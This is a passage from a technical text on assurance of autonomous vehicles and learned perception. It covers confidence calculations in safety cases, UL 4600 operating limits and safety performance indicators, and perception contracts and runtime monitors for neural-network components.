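Shared causes introduce the most error when people multiply doubts together, as they often do for back-up systems. Suppose the carmaker fits a second distance sensor, and each sensor fails on 1 approach in 100. If the failures are independent, both sensors fail on 1 approach in 10,000. If fog causes every failure, both fail on 1 in 100, and the second sensor adds no protection. Without evidence of independence, the only safe estimate of the chance that both fail is the smaller of their individual chances of failure. The two inertial units on Ariane 5 failed together from a shared cause.

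### Confidence that changes during operation

The doubts in the table are averages that the carmaker fixes before anyone drives the car. A car that is already in fog could use a more current figure. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, developed an early method for calculating one:

1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write down which combination of them is enough for safety.
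2. Build a monitor for each assumption that estimates, from recent observations, the probability that the assumption holds.
3. Combine the estimates, for example by multiplying them if safety needs every assumption.

The monitors need to be *calibrated*: for example, an assumption should hold about 80% of the time when its monitor gives 0.8. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the average error of the combined figure as a prediction of safety is at most the sum of three terms: how often the real system is safe in ways that the model does not allow, how often the model is safe although the assumptions fail, and the calibration error of the combined monitor.

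The method was tested in simulation on two systems with neural-network controllers: an underpowered car that has to climb a hill within 110 time steps, and an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and sometimes has a stuck fin. The tests measured how often a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen safe case than to a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would achieve 0.5. Multiplying the scores of two monitors achieved 0.78 for the car and 0.82 for the vehicle, compared with 0.70 and 0.80 for the better single monitor.

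The average calibration error of the product was 0.13 for the car and 0.11 for the vehicle. An estimate that is typically wrong by more than ten percentage points is accurate enough to warn a driver to slow down, but not to justify a doubt of 0.001. Making the car's monitors more cautious also did not correct overconfidence in the highest scores. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning, not to make the final decision about safety.

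Multiplying the estimates treats the assumptions as independent. Ruchkin and colleagues consider this cautious unless the assumptions share a cause of failure. With back-up sensors, where one working sensor is enough, a shared cause does make treating them as independent too optimistic. When safety needs every assumption to hold, a shared cause instead makes the product too low. If two assumptions each hold 90% of the time and always fail together, both hold 90% of the time, but the product is only 81%.

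### The dispute over numbers

Some engineers want numbers throughout a safety case. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues start from a numerical safety target for the whole system and use fault trees to divide it among the components. They argue that claims about learned components need to be probabilistic because the components' behaviour is uncertain, and that people already accept some risk in every practical application. Their estimates also depend on an *operational profile*, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. The braking car needs one too, because how much we should doubt its assumption about the road depends on where people drive.

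The best-known case against such calculations is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA study of twelve techniques for calculating confidence in the conclusion of a safety argument. For each technique, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce the inventors' example, then changed it to see whether the technique would give an implausible answer. Nine of the twelve did. Only two techniques had been assessed empirically, and the inventors of the others typically offered one worked example with a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway conclude that nobody should recommend these techniques for deciding whether to put a critical system into service until they have been validated further.

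They advise readers to try extreme cases first. One technique they describe calculates confidence in a computation as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and in its proof. With equal weights, a perfect proof of a specification that is certainly wrong would give 50% confidence. The sum bound passes this test because a doubt of 1 about any assumption reduces the calculated confidence to zero. But the test checks only the arithmetic, so the result is still unfounded if the individual doubts were made up.

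Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, defend a limited use of numbers. They agree that numbers can mislead, and cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about seals in cold weather. But words can mislead too, as when people understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want assessors to check an argument's logic and answer its defeaters before calculating anything.

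They used to recommend adding doubts or multiplying confidences at every step. They no longer do so in general, because the result for the top claim is always very low and hardly depends on how the argument works. They now choose the calculation according to how the subclaims are related. For three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the choice makes a large difference:

| Relation between the subclaims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent claim |
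|---|---|---|
| All necessary, dependence unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All necessary, independent | Product of the confidences | 0.61 |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95, where the last two figures suppose that the earlier subclaims are true | 0.76 |
| Each covers an equal share of the situations | Average | 0.85 |
| All address the same doubts and overlap completely | Largest confidence | 0.90 |
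| All address the same doubts independently | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

The braking proof needs all its assumptions, so the first row applies. The fourth row, with unequal shares, becomes relevant if the carmaker adds the rain sensor, the 16 m/s limit and a second contract for wet roads. If that contract works on 90% of wet approaches, the doubt about the road falls from 0.02 to 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, and the total falls to 0.0081. The obstacle is then the largest source of doubt, and further work on rain would help little.

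Bloomfield and Rushby state that their method escapes Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but it can still give odd results. In one of their examples, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90%. If the two are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. They then multiply this by 90%, their confidence that the two are diverse and independent, and get 89.5%. Adding good evidence has lowered confidence below the 95% from testing alone. If only independence is in doubt, confidence should be at least 95%, because that is the figure even if the two overlap completely. In another example, they average their confidence in three subclaims that all seem necessary and get 96%, whereas adding the doubts would give 88%. They point out that the average ignores how the subclaims depend on each other, and for such cases they recommend a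 Bayesian network, which models these dependencies.

Practitioners also have significant doubts that anyone can reliably calculate an absolute probability for a safety case, according to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. The paper still uses Assurance 2.0 because comparisons between parts of a case may inform a decision to deploy. Rushby takes a similar position in the slides *Confidence Measures*, where assessors use summed doubts to find the weak parts of an argument but not to decide whether to accept it.

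The braking car shows why this narrower use is easier to defend. The doubt about the road remains the largest in the original table unless its estimate is more than four times too high, and a rough check of the weather records can rule that out. To defend the total of 0.0261 to a regulator, the carmaker would need good evidence for every term and a reason to believe no term is missing.

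## Operating limits and measured indicators under UL 4600

The doubts in the braking car's table are estimates that the carmaker makes before it sells any cars. Cars in use produce data that could confirm or contradict these estimates, and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to collect such data and act on it. The standard covers vehicles that drive without human supervision, so suppose the carmaker builds its braking controller into a driverless taxi. The assumption about speed is then easy to discharge, because the taxi's own software chooses the speed. The assumption about rain is harder, because the taxi has no driver to notice rain and slow down.

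### What UL 4600 requires

The first edition of UL 4600 appeared in April 2020 and the current one, the third, in March 2023. The latest edition added examples for trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The standard requires a safety case and lists what that case has to address, but it does not prescribe particular sensors or designs. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard as a set of numbered clauses, each with "prompt elements" that range from mandatory to recommended and include known pitfalls. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who helped write the standard, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that manufacturers have to address only what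 matters for their vehicle.

The safety case has to cover more than the vehicle. The scope statement in UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), uses the word "item" for everything on which safety materially depends, including infrastructure, services and support processes. If an autonomous taxi needs clean sensors, the cleaning crew's work is part of the item. A contract for the vehicle alone could list clean sensors as an assumption, but under UL 4600 the manufacturer has to argue that the sensors are clean.

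UL calls its requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so conformance does not establish that a vehicle is safe. Manufacturers check conformance through both self-assessment and independent assessment. The standard is voluntary unless a regulator or a customer demands it. European type approval for automated vehicles requires a safety argument, but a manufacturer can write one without following UL 4600.

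### The operational design domain as an assumption

The carmaker defines an operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which it designs the taxi to operate. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the usual source of the term, gives the example of a driverless truck that may operate only in daytime, inside one sea port and on specified roads to a distribution centre. The ODD acts as the assumption in a contract that guarantees the whole vehicle drives with acceptably low risk.

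ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known by its number, ISO 34503, provides a common vocabulary and format for writing an ODD. It groups conditions into scenery, such as roads and bridges; environmental conditions, such as weather; and dynamic elements, such as traffic. An ODD for the taxi could contain these entries:

- **Roads:** city streets in the area of service, with descents of at most 1%.
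- **Surface:** dry.
- **Visibility:** at least 60 m.
- **Speed:** at most 20 m/s.

ISO 34503 also distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, the set of conditions the vehicle will meet where its owner plans to use it. The assumption holds if the target domain lies inside the ODD. This check has the same form as E₅ ⊆ A for Ariane 5. For the taxi, the check fails in any city with rain.

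An ODD usually covers only part of what the proofs assume. For example, the taxi's ODD does not mention hot brakes or a sensor error above 2 m. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) also points out that the limits for a whole vehicle do not always match the limits of the data used to build its learned components.

### From a claim about rain to a claim about detection

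When a vehicle leaves its ODD, either a person or the system has to perform what SAE International calls the fallback. At Level 3 of its scale, the system prompts a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds. At Level 4, which includes the taxi, the system itself must be able to reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. This may mean stopping in the lane or pulling over.

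Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, set out an argument for this in GSN. Their example is an automated truck whose ODD excludes heavy snowfall. The top goal is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD, and three goals support it:

- The truck determines the conditions correctly, including snowfall.
- It compares them with the permitted conditions and recognises that it has left the ODD.
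- It then carries out the manoeuvre that leads to a minimal risk condition.

Loba and colleagues start from a general pattern that contains only the first two goals. They add the third for this truck and comment that its absence would point to a flaw in the pattern. A truck that recognised every snowstorm but kept driving would still satisfy the first two goals.

The same argument works for the taxi. If the carmaker excludes wet roads from the ODD, it no longer needs the false claim that the road is always dry, but it does need claims like those for the rain sensor and speed limiter, now with time limits: the taxi recognises a wet road within 10 s, slows from 20 to 16 m/s within another 2 s, and then leaves the traffic and stops. This fallback happens outside the ODD, where the main contract guarantees nothing, so it needs its own contract with a weaker assumption. The proof for wet roads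 provides one for speeds below 16 m/s.

The earlier estimate was that 2% of approaches happen on a wet road. Suppose a shower starts once every 10 hours of driving and the taxi fails to recognise one shower in 1,000. The missed showers leave a doubt of 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002. In the showers it does recognise, the taxi drives too fast for up to 12 s, which is at most 12/36,000 = 0.00033 of its driving time. If emergencies are no more common when rain starts than at other times, the doubt about the road falls from 0.02 to about 0.00035. Almost all of the remaining doubt comes from the delay, so a faster detector would help more than a more reliable one.

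These figures depend on what the detector measures. An ordinary rain sensor detects drops on the windscreen, but a road stays wet after the rain stops, and a burst water main can flood a street on a dry day. The designer needs a detector that measures water on the road or, better still, poor grip.

SAE International adds that a brief change in conditions, such as a short stretch of faded lane markings, need not count as leaving the ODD, and that the driving system determines when a fallback is necessary. This is sensible for driving, but it leaves the contract's assumption without a clear boundary. The carmaker can set a clear boundary by writing the tolerance into the assumption, for example that the taxi never drives above 16 m/s on a wet road for more than 12 s at a time. The carmaker then has to treat those 12 s as a remaining risk, as in the calculation above.

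The narrower ODD also has drawbacks, because the taxi no longer runs in the rain and each false alarm leaves it stopped at the roadside, where other drivers have to avoid it. A graded response can reduce these drawbacks. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes research in which vehicles that monitor their ODD reduce their functions as they approach a limit. The taxi could similarly continue at 16 m/s in rain if the carmaker had enough evidence for the wet-road contract.

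### Assumptions about other road users

The taxi also depends on what other people do. IEEE 2846, a standard from 2022, lists, for common driving situations, the quantities about which a safety model needs a reasonable assumption, such as how hard the car in front may brake or how fast a pedestrian may walk. It does not fix the values, so manufacturers and regulators have to choose and defend them.

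Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a model that uses such assumptions. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the company Mobileye proposed it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. For a car that follows another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here v is the speed of the following car, ρ its response time, a the most it may accelerate during that time, and b the least braking it then applies. The car in front travels at speed w and brakes at no more than B.

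If the car in front is standing still and the taxi does not accelerate, the formula again gives 43.3 m. If both cars travel at 20 m/s and B is 8 m/s², it gives 10 + 33.3 − 25 = 18.3 m. The assumption about the other car's braking lets the taxi follow 25 m closer. But if the car in front hits a lorry and stops dead, the assumption is false, and a taxi following at exactly 18.3 m hits the car at about 17 m/s.

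RSS is meant to guarantee that a car does not cause a collision, not that it is never in one. A larger B covers more of what other drivers do, but it increases the following distance, and on a busy road other cars will move into the gap. Manufacturers can easily check the assumption that the car in front brakes no harder than B, because every taxi in the fleet can record this braking.

### Safety performance indicators

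Such records matter to the safety case only if somebody has decided in advance which claims they could contradict. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines a *safety performance indicator* (SPI) as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the argument needs repair.

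Other measurements are ordinary performance indicators. Smooth cornering pleases passengers, but it is an SPI only if a claim in the safety case depends on it. A camera's 1% miss rate for objects is not an SPI either, because it doesn't indicate how many misses the vehicle can tolerate when its other sensors are also working.

An SPI also differs from a monitor that stops the vehicle. Koopman and Kane give the example of a safety case that allows one incident of a certain type in 100 million km. When a vehicle has such an incident, it may be the one allowed or part of a trend, and only fleet-wide records can show which.

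For the taxi's claim about wet roads, an SPI could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The taxi fails to recognise a wet road less than once in 10,000 hours of driving |
| Measurement | Engineers compare the taxis' records with roadside sensors and weather radar, and count the misses |
| Threshold | Seven misses in 30,000 hours |
| Response | Limit all taxis to 16 m/s, find the cause, then change the detector or the ODD and revise the safety case |

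The rate in the claim matches the earlier figures of one shower in 10 hours and one miss in 1,000 showers. The measurement needs a source other than the taxi's own detector, because a taxi that does not recognise a wet road records it as dry.

Some SPIs are *lagging* indicators, such as the number of collisions, which count harm that has already happened. Others are *leading* indicators, which detect problems before anyone is hurt. The count of missed wet roads is one, since most misses will not end in a crash. Ratiu and colleagues explain that lagging indicators alone are not enough under UL 4600. The response to a detected problem can range from lowering speed to grounding the whole fleet, and it has to come quickly because a large fleet repeats the same mistake many times a day.

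### How many hours are enough

A short period without misses is only weak evidence for the claim. If misses occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT). This chance falls to 5% when λT = ln 20, or about 3. After T hours without a miss, we can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/T (the *rule of three*). To support a rate below 1 in 10,000 hours, the taxis need about 30,000 hours without a miss. One taxi driving 10 hours a day would take more than eight years to reach that total, but a fleet of 100 would take a month.

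If there are misses, the carmaker needs more hours to support the same claim:

| Misses | Hours needed for a rate below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The SPI's threshold of seven comes from the opposite calculation. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000 hours, the taxis would miss an average of three wet roads in 30,000 hours, and the chance of seven or more misses would be about 3%. Seven misses are therefore good evidence that the claim is false. One to six misses leave the question open, so an SPI that has not crossed its threshold may mean only that there is still too little evidence.

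The carmaker should count showers rather than hours, because in a dry July the fleet could complete 30,000 hours without a shower and so without a miss. The SPI would then show no violation, just as a contract holds vacuously when its assumption is false. Under the figures above, 30,000 hours should contain about 3,000 showers.

The rule also assumes that nothing important changes, but software, traffic and streets all change. One contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among system-safety engineers, agrees with Koopman that such assumptions are normally wrong but still finds the calculation useful because it shows what the evidence could support in the best case, which is still too little for some claims.

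### Monitoring contracts while the system runs

Engineers can also check a contract's assumptions directly during operation. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) addresses assumptions that nobody can discharge before the environment is known. Its method proves the component's guarantee before deployment and adds a monitor that checks the assumption afterwards.

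The monitor usually sits inside the component's code, where it receives inputs only after a software library has processed them. The library may change their form, so Sokolsky and colleagues add a second proof that an alarm corresponds to a violation of the assumption in the environment. For example, if the taxi's library replaced a missing distance reading with the previous one, the monitor would receive an unbroken series of readings while the sensor was failing.

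The monitor can prevent an accident only if it detects the violation early enough.

| Assumption | When the taxi can detect that it is false |
|---|---|
| Speed at most 20 m/s | At once, from the wheel sensors |
| Visibility at least 60 m | Within seconds, if a sensor measures fog |
| Road dry | Within seconds for visible water; perhaps only when the tyres slip for clear ice |
| Braking at least 6 m/s² | Only during hard braking |
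| Distance error at most 2 m | Only from later readings, closer to the obstacle |
| Obstacle stationary | When it moves, which may be too late |

A taxi that detects weak braking only while it brakes may be unable to avoid the obstacle, as in the wet-road crash, but engineers can still use such late observations in an SPI to protect the rest of the fleet. For example, after each stop they can use data from the last few metres to calculate the error in the first distance reading.

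Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, monitor a different kind of assumption, the failure rates that engineers take from handbooks. Their example is a driverless vehicle that carries goods in a factory and could fail to detect an obstacle. They use a fault tree to find the parts whose failure matters most and calculate the highest failure rate that the safety target allows for each. They write that rate into a contract linked to the confidence argument in the safety case. An algorithm counts failures in operation and marks the contract as broken if the observed rate reaches the limit, so that engineers know which part of the argument to revisit. The vehicle's diagnostics miss some dangerous failures, which people have to enter by hand, so the count is too low if nobody notices them.

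For the vehicle's control system, the contract allows at most 3.41 × 10⁻¹² failures per hour. By the rule of three, supporting that rate would take about 880 billion hours without a failure, or 100 million years of operation. Monitoring could therefore never support this claim, although a single failure could refute it. The limit is so low partly because Jaradat and Punnekkat compare the probability of a failure in a whole year with a target of 10⁻⁷ per *hour*. Applying the target to the hourly rate would reduce the requirement to about 30 million hours without a failure, which 1,000 vehicles could collect in three and a half years of continuous operation.

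Ratiu and colleagues point out other limits of indicators and monitors. A claim can be false although its SPI shows no violation, a large safety case has too many claims to give each one an SPI, and a response may come too late to prevent harm. They propose additional indicators, *meta-SPIs*, to check whether the SPIs work. One detects losses that occur although no indicator lower in the argument has shown a violation. This check is useful, but it is a lagging indicator because it can detect the problem only after a loss.

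### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. A safety case for robotaxis on American streets therefore needs to include the claim that the cars stop for these buses. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, after a video from Atlanta showed one of its cars driving around such a bus. In a letter in NHTSA's files, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars during the school year. At least five happened after Waymo had updated its software to correct the problem. In December Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

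Monitoring the ODD would not have prevented these incidents, because the cars are meant to drive on city streets with school buses. Collision statistics would not have revealed the problem either, since Waymo knew of no injuries from it. A suitable leading indicator would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars pass illegally. The cameras on Austin's buses provided the kind of independent measurement that the taxi needs for wet roads.

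The software still passed stopped buses after the update, which contradicted a second claim, that the correction worked. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure to support a claim that the repaired software passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped buses.

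## Contracts for learned perception

Suppose the carmaker replaces the taxi's distance sensor with a camera and a neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from example images instead of following written rules. The controller's proof does not change and still assumes that the measured distance is wrong by at most 2 m for any obstacle within 60 m. Someone still has to support that assumption.

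Ideally, the network's own contract would guarantee that it reports what is in front of the car. But the network receives only pixel values, and nobody has a formula that separates images of an obstacle 50 m away from all other images. If such a formula existed, the carmaker could use it instead of the network. In 2018 Păsăreanu and colleagues noted that researchers had no agreed formal definition of correctness for such networks, and the survey by Li and colleagues found that few papers state their assumptions about networks explicitly. Testing every image is also impossible, because there are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels.

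Păsăreanu and colleagues first tried contracts for small regions of inputs. They grouped training inputs that had the same correct label, then tried to prove that the network gives that label to every input within a distance r of a group's centre c:

|x − c| < r ⇒ Label(x) = Label(c)

This approach worked for a network that advises drones on how to avoid each other and takes only five numbers as input. The proofs cover 177 regions, although in 52 of these they exclude only particular wrong labels. Such contracts are much less useful for a network that takes camera images. They cover faint noise added to a known picture of a road junction, but not a photograph of the same junction in the rain, which differs in almost every pixel.

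Later methods treat the camera and the network as one unit and describe which estimates it produces for a given true state of the vehicle.

### The weakest condition on the network's estimates

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) starts from what the rest of the system needs. Its example is an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the line and heading relative to it, and a controller steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and 35° of its direction.

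To get a finite model, they divide the taxiway into three strips (left, centre and right) and the headings into three ranges. The method then has four steps:

1. Combine the controller and the aircraft's motion in one model, leave out the camera and network, and check that the aircraft stays safe if every estimate is correct.
2. Allow the estimates to take any value, and mark every step that takes the aircraft off the taxiway or turns it too far as an error.
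3. Work backwards from the errors and exclude every situation in which the right estimates could no longer prevent one.
4. Keep the sequences of estimates that remain. They form the weakest assumption, and any network that produces only these sequences keeps the aircraft safe.

None of these steps uses images or the network's internals. The result also tolerates many mistakes by the network. If the aircraft is in the right strip and heading further right, it has to turn left, and three of the nine possible estimates make the controller do so. The network may therefore mistakenly report the centre strip, as long as it reports the heading correctly. An industrial partner used rules like this to help write requirements for the network.

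The size of the benefit follows from the error rates that Păsăreanu and colleagues print for one version of TaxiNet:

| True state | Reported left | Reported centre or straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the left strip | 31.9% | 68.1% | 0% |
| In the centre strip | 0.2% | 96.2% | 3.6% |
| In the right strip | 0% | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| Heading left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Heading straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
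| Heading right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

For an aircraft in the right strip and heading right, the network's two estimates are both correct about 31% of the time (0.602 × 0.516), but it gives one of the three safe estimates about 74% of the time. Counting only exact answers would make the network look far more dangerous in this situation than it is.

The full assumption depends on the aircraft's true position, which is not available during operation. So Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute a stricter version that depends only on the estimates, and use it as a monitor that stops the system at the first estimate it excludes. The monitor has 7 states, compared with 99 for the model of the controller and aircraft. With 101 strips instead of three, the monitor has 301 states, compared with 92,709 for the model, and takes 82 s to compute.

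A model checker confirmed that, in the model, the monitored system never reaches an error. But the chance that the monitor has stopped the aircraft approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though more slowly if the network is more accurate. With the rates in the table, the monitor would intervene after about 15 estimates on average, so the aircraft would rarely reach the runway.

It may seem surprising that the estimates alone are enough. In the model, the aircraft starts on the centre line, each estimate determines a command, and each command determines the next position. The monitor's seven states are the seven combinations of strip and heading that the aircraft can reach without an error. In effect, the monitor works out the true position from the commands, as a navigator does without landmarks. This leaves an informal claim:

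*The aircraft starts on the centre line, responds to every command as the model predicts, and can stop safely whenever the monitor intervenes.*

A gust of wind or a slippery taxiway could make the claim of predictable steering false, and the monitor would not detect it. The contract still makes the claim easier to find, because the model of the aircraft's motion is only a few lines long and a reviewer can challenge each line. Tests of the whole system might include a gust by chance, but a reviewer could not learn from a record of successful runs that safety depended on predictable steering.

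The braking car cannot use such a monitor. At 20 m/s, its weakest assumption is that the network reports 46 m or less before the obstacle is closer than 43.3 m. This allows a reading of 90 m when the obstacle is 55 m away, as long as a low enough reading follows in time. But the assumption is about the true distance, and a monitor that has only the network's estimates would have to stop the car about 0.8 s after it set off, because an obstacle might have been just over 60 m ahead at the start. The car therefore needs a second source, such as radar.

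### Bounding the error and testing the bound

Sayan Mitra, Chiao Hsieh and colleagues at the University of Illinois developed *perception contracts*, which limit how wrong the estimates may be. Such a contract assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of acceptable estimates, and has to meet two conditions:

- **Conformance:** in every state x in the region covered, and in all the environmental conditions covered, the estimate lies in M(x).
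- **Correctness:** the system meets its safety requirement even if perception returns any value in M(x) at every step.

The braking car's 2 m limit is a simple case, with the same bound at every distance. Engineers can prove correctness from the equations of motion, but they can only test conformance, because they have no formal model of the camera and network.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, learn the bound from data. In one case, an aircraft lands using a camera, starting 2.3 km from the touchdown point. Their algorithm works as follows:

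1. Sample many combinations of aircraft position and light, and run the real perception code on simulated images of them.
2. Fit one function to the average estimate in each state and another to the error, so that the bound covers a chosen share of the samples.
3. Calculate every path the aircraft could take if the estimates stayed within the bound.
4. If some paths leave the safe corridor, divide the starting positions into smaller sets, drop the lighting conditions with the largest errors, and repeat. If all of them leave it, report a counterexample.

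The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured share is likely to be from the true one. For a gap of at most ε, except with probability δ, the algorithm needs

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. With ε = 1% and δ = 0.1%, that is about 34,500, and the study used 40,000. After 12 rounds of refinement, 92.4% of the estimates were within the bound. (Strictly, the inequality applies to a bound chosen before sampling, whereas this one was fitted to the same samples.)

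In 30 new simulated landings in the approved light, the aircraft always stayed in the corridor, and 98.6% of the estimates conformed to the contract. But the proof requires every estimate to conform. Each landing produced about 1,000 estimates, so an average of about 14 per landing broke the contract. Unless these were concentrated in a few landings, the proof covered hardly any of the 30. The successful landings are separate evidence of safety, but by the rule of three they support only the claim that the failure rate is below about 10%.

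In a second case, a racing drone, conformance was only 72.4%. The drone completed all 20 simulated flights in the approved conditions and failed 19 of 20 outside them.

The informal claim for both is:

*Every estimate in operation stays within the bound, or the system tolerates those that don't, and the images in operation resemble the samples.*

The contract shows the first part much more clearly than whole-system testing would. Someone who saw only that all 30 landings succeeded would have no reason to suspect that perception had exceeded its limits hundreds of times. The second part is equally necessary for whole-system tests in the same simulator. Li, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the distribution of images staying the same after deployment.

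The method also identifies conditions to exclude. In otherwise normal light, glare from the sun at an angle of about 14° to 23° to the runway prevented the software from finding the runway's key points. Eight of ten simulated landings outside the approved lighting conditions failed. These results can help define an operational design domain, although they cover only the two properties of light that the study varied.

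Tests at particular positions also don't guarantee anything about the positions between them. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) describes how to extend an error bound from a tested point to its surroundings if the error changes only gradually. For example, if the error is 1 m at one point and changes by at most 0.2 m for every metre of movement, it is at most 2 m anywhere within 5 m of that point. But the limit on how fast the error changes is itself estimated from data.

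### Using the contract while driving

A perception contract gives the possible estimates for a known true state, but a moving car has the estimate and needs the possible true states. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore reverse it. For an estimate y, the set

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

contains every true state that could have produced it. The car then acts as if the most dangerous of these states were the true one. If a reading of 50 m could come from an obstacle anywhere between 45 and 55 m away, the controller uses 45 m. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had already used learned contracts of this reversed kind for control.

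The theorem behind the correction requires that any action safe in the most dangerous state is also safe in the others. Braking for the nearest possible obstacle meets this condition if the obstacle is the only danger, but it may not if another car is close behind.

Miao and colleagues tested the method in the driving simulator CARLA on a car that keeps its lane and follows another vehicle. They used 54 scenarios, combining three stretches of road, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car completed all of them safely with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather with two real networks. The correction made 33 of the other 45 safe and lengthened journeys by 2.8% on average.

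In the 12 remaining failures, the true state was outside the calculated set. Here the contract has a clear advantage over whole-system testing, which would have reported the failures without linking them to a particular false assumption. The researchers had trained another neural network to calculate the set, using about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states. On new data, the set contained the true state only 91.2% of the time. The safety of the correction therefore depends on a second learned component, whose accuracy someone also has to establish.

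### Models built from error rates

Neither kind of contract shows how dangerous the system is when the network violates the contract. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, give this as a reason to model the network by its measured error rates instead. Several of them had worked on TaxiNet, and they build on the approach in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which used 11,108 test images.

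Engineers run the network on images whose true state they know, and count how often each state s leads to each estimate y. Dividing each count by the total for s gives a probability α(s)(y), as in the table of TaxiNet's error rates. They then combine these probabilities with the controller g and the equations of motion f. The chance of moving from state s to state s′ in one step is the sum of α(s)(y) over all estimates y for which f(s, g(y)) = s′. When the aircraft is in the right strip and heading right, this gives a 74% chance of turning back towards a straight course and a 26% chance of an error. A model checker can then calculate the risk for a whole journey.

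The calculation uses the same probabilities each time the aircraft is in the same state. It therefore depends on this claim:

*The test images represent those in operation, and the chance of an error depends only on the current state, not on earlier errors.*

A camera network's misses are often not independent. Suppose the braking car's camera takes ten images a second, and the network misses the obstacle in 10% of them. At 20 m/s, the camera takes seven images while the car is between 60 m and 46 m from the obstacle. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the obstacle in all seven is one in ten million. If low sun causes every miss and lasts for the whole approach, the chance is one in ten.

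Whole-system testing does not depend on this half of the claim, because consecutive images in a test run are taken in the same sunlight. The error-rate model introduces the assumption, which is easy to overlook because it is never stated and follows only from the table having one row per state. Engineers can check it by counting how often errors occur in succession. They can also simulate complete runs, as ScenicProver does.

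Watson and colleagues deal with one shared cause by building a separate model for each environmental condition. TaxiNet's heading estimate was correct for 91.25% of images in a bright set but only 53.87% in a dark one. A test set with equal numbers of both would give 72.6%, which is wrong for any journey entirely in bright or entirely in dark conditions. Watson and colleagues treat a journey as a sequence of stretches, each with its own condition and length. If 1% of journeys fail in a bright stretch and 5% of the rest fail in the dark stretch that follows, the total risk is 1% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.95%. Their formula does the same calculation with matrices, which also record where the aircraft is when the light changes. The paper also gives rules that bound the risk when nobody knows the order of the stretches in advance.

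The assumption of independent errors then has to hold only within each condition, but the safety case also needs a claim that the experts have listed every relevant condition. A reviewer can challenge that list more easily than the layout of a table.

The error rates are also uncertain. If a network detects an obstacle in all of 100 test images, a simple model sets the chance of a miss to zero, although the true rate could be as high as 3%. Detection may also be worse at the far end of a distance range than the average for that range suggests. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, replace each probability with an interval wide enough to allow for both effects, and prove that the resulting model is unlikely to overstate safety. They tested it on an automatic emergency brake in CARLA, with the object detector YOLO11. Its safety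 estimates were conservative, as intended, while those of simpler models were not. The intervals do not account for test images taken on roads unlike those where the system will be used.

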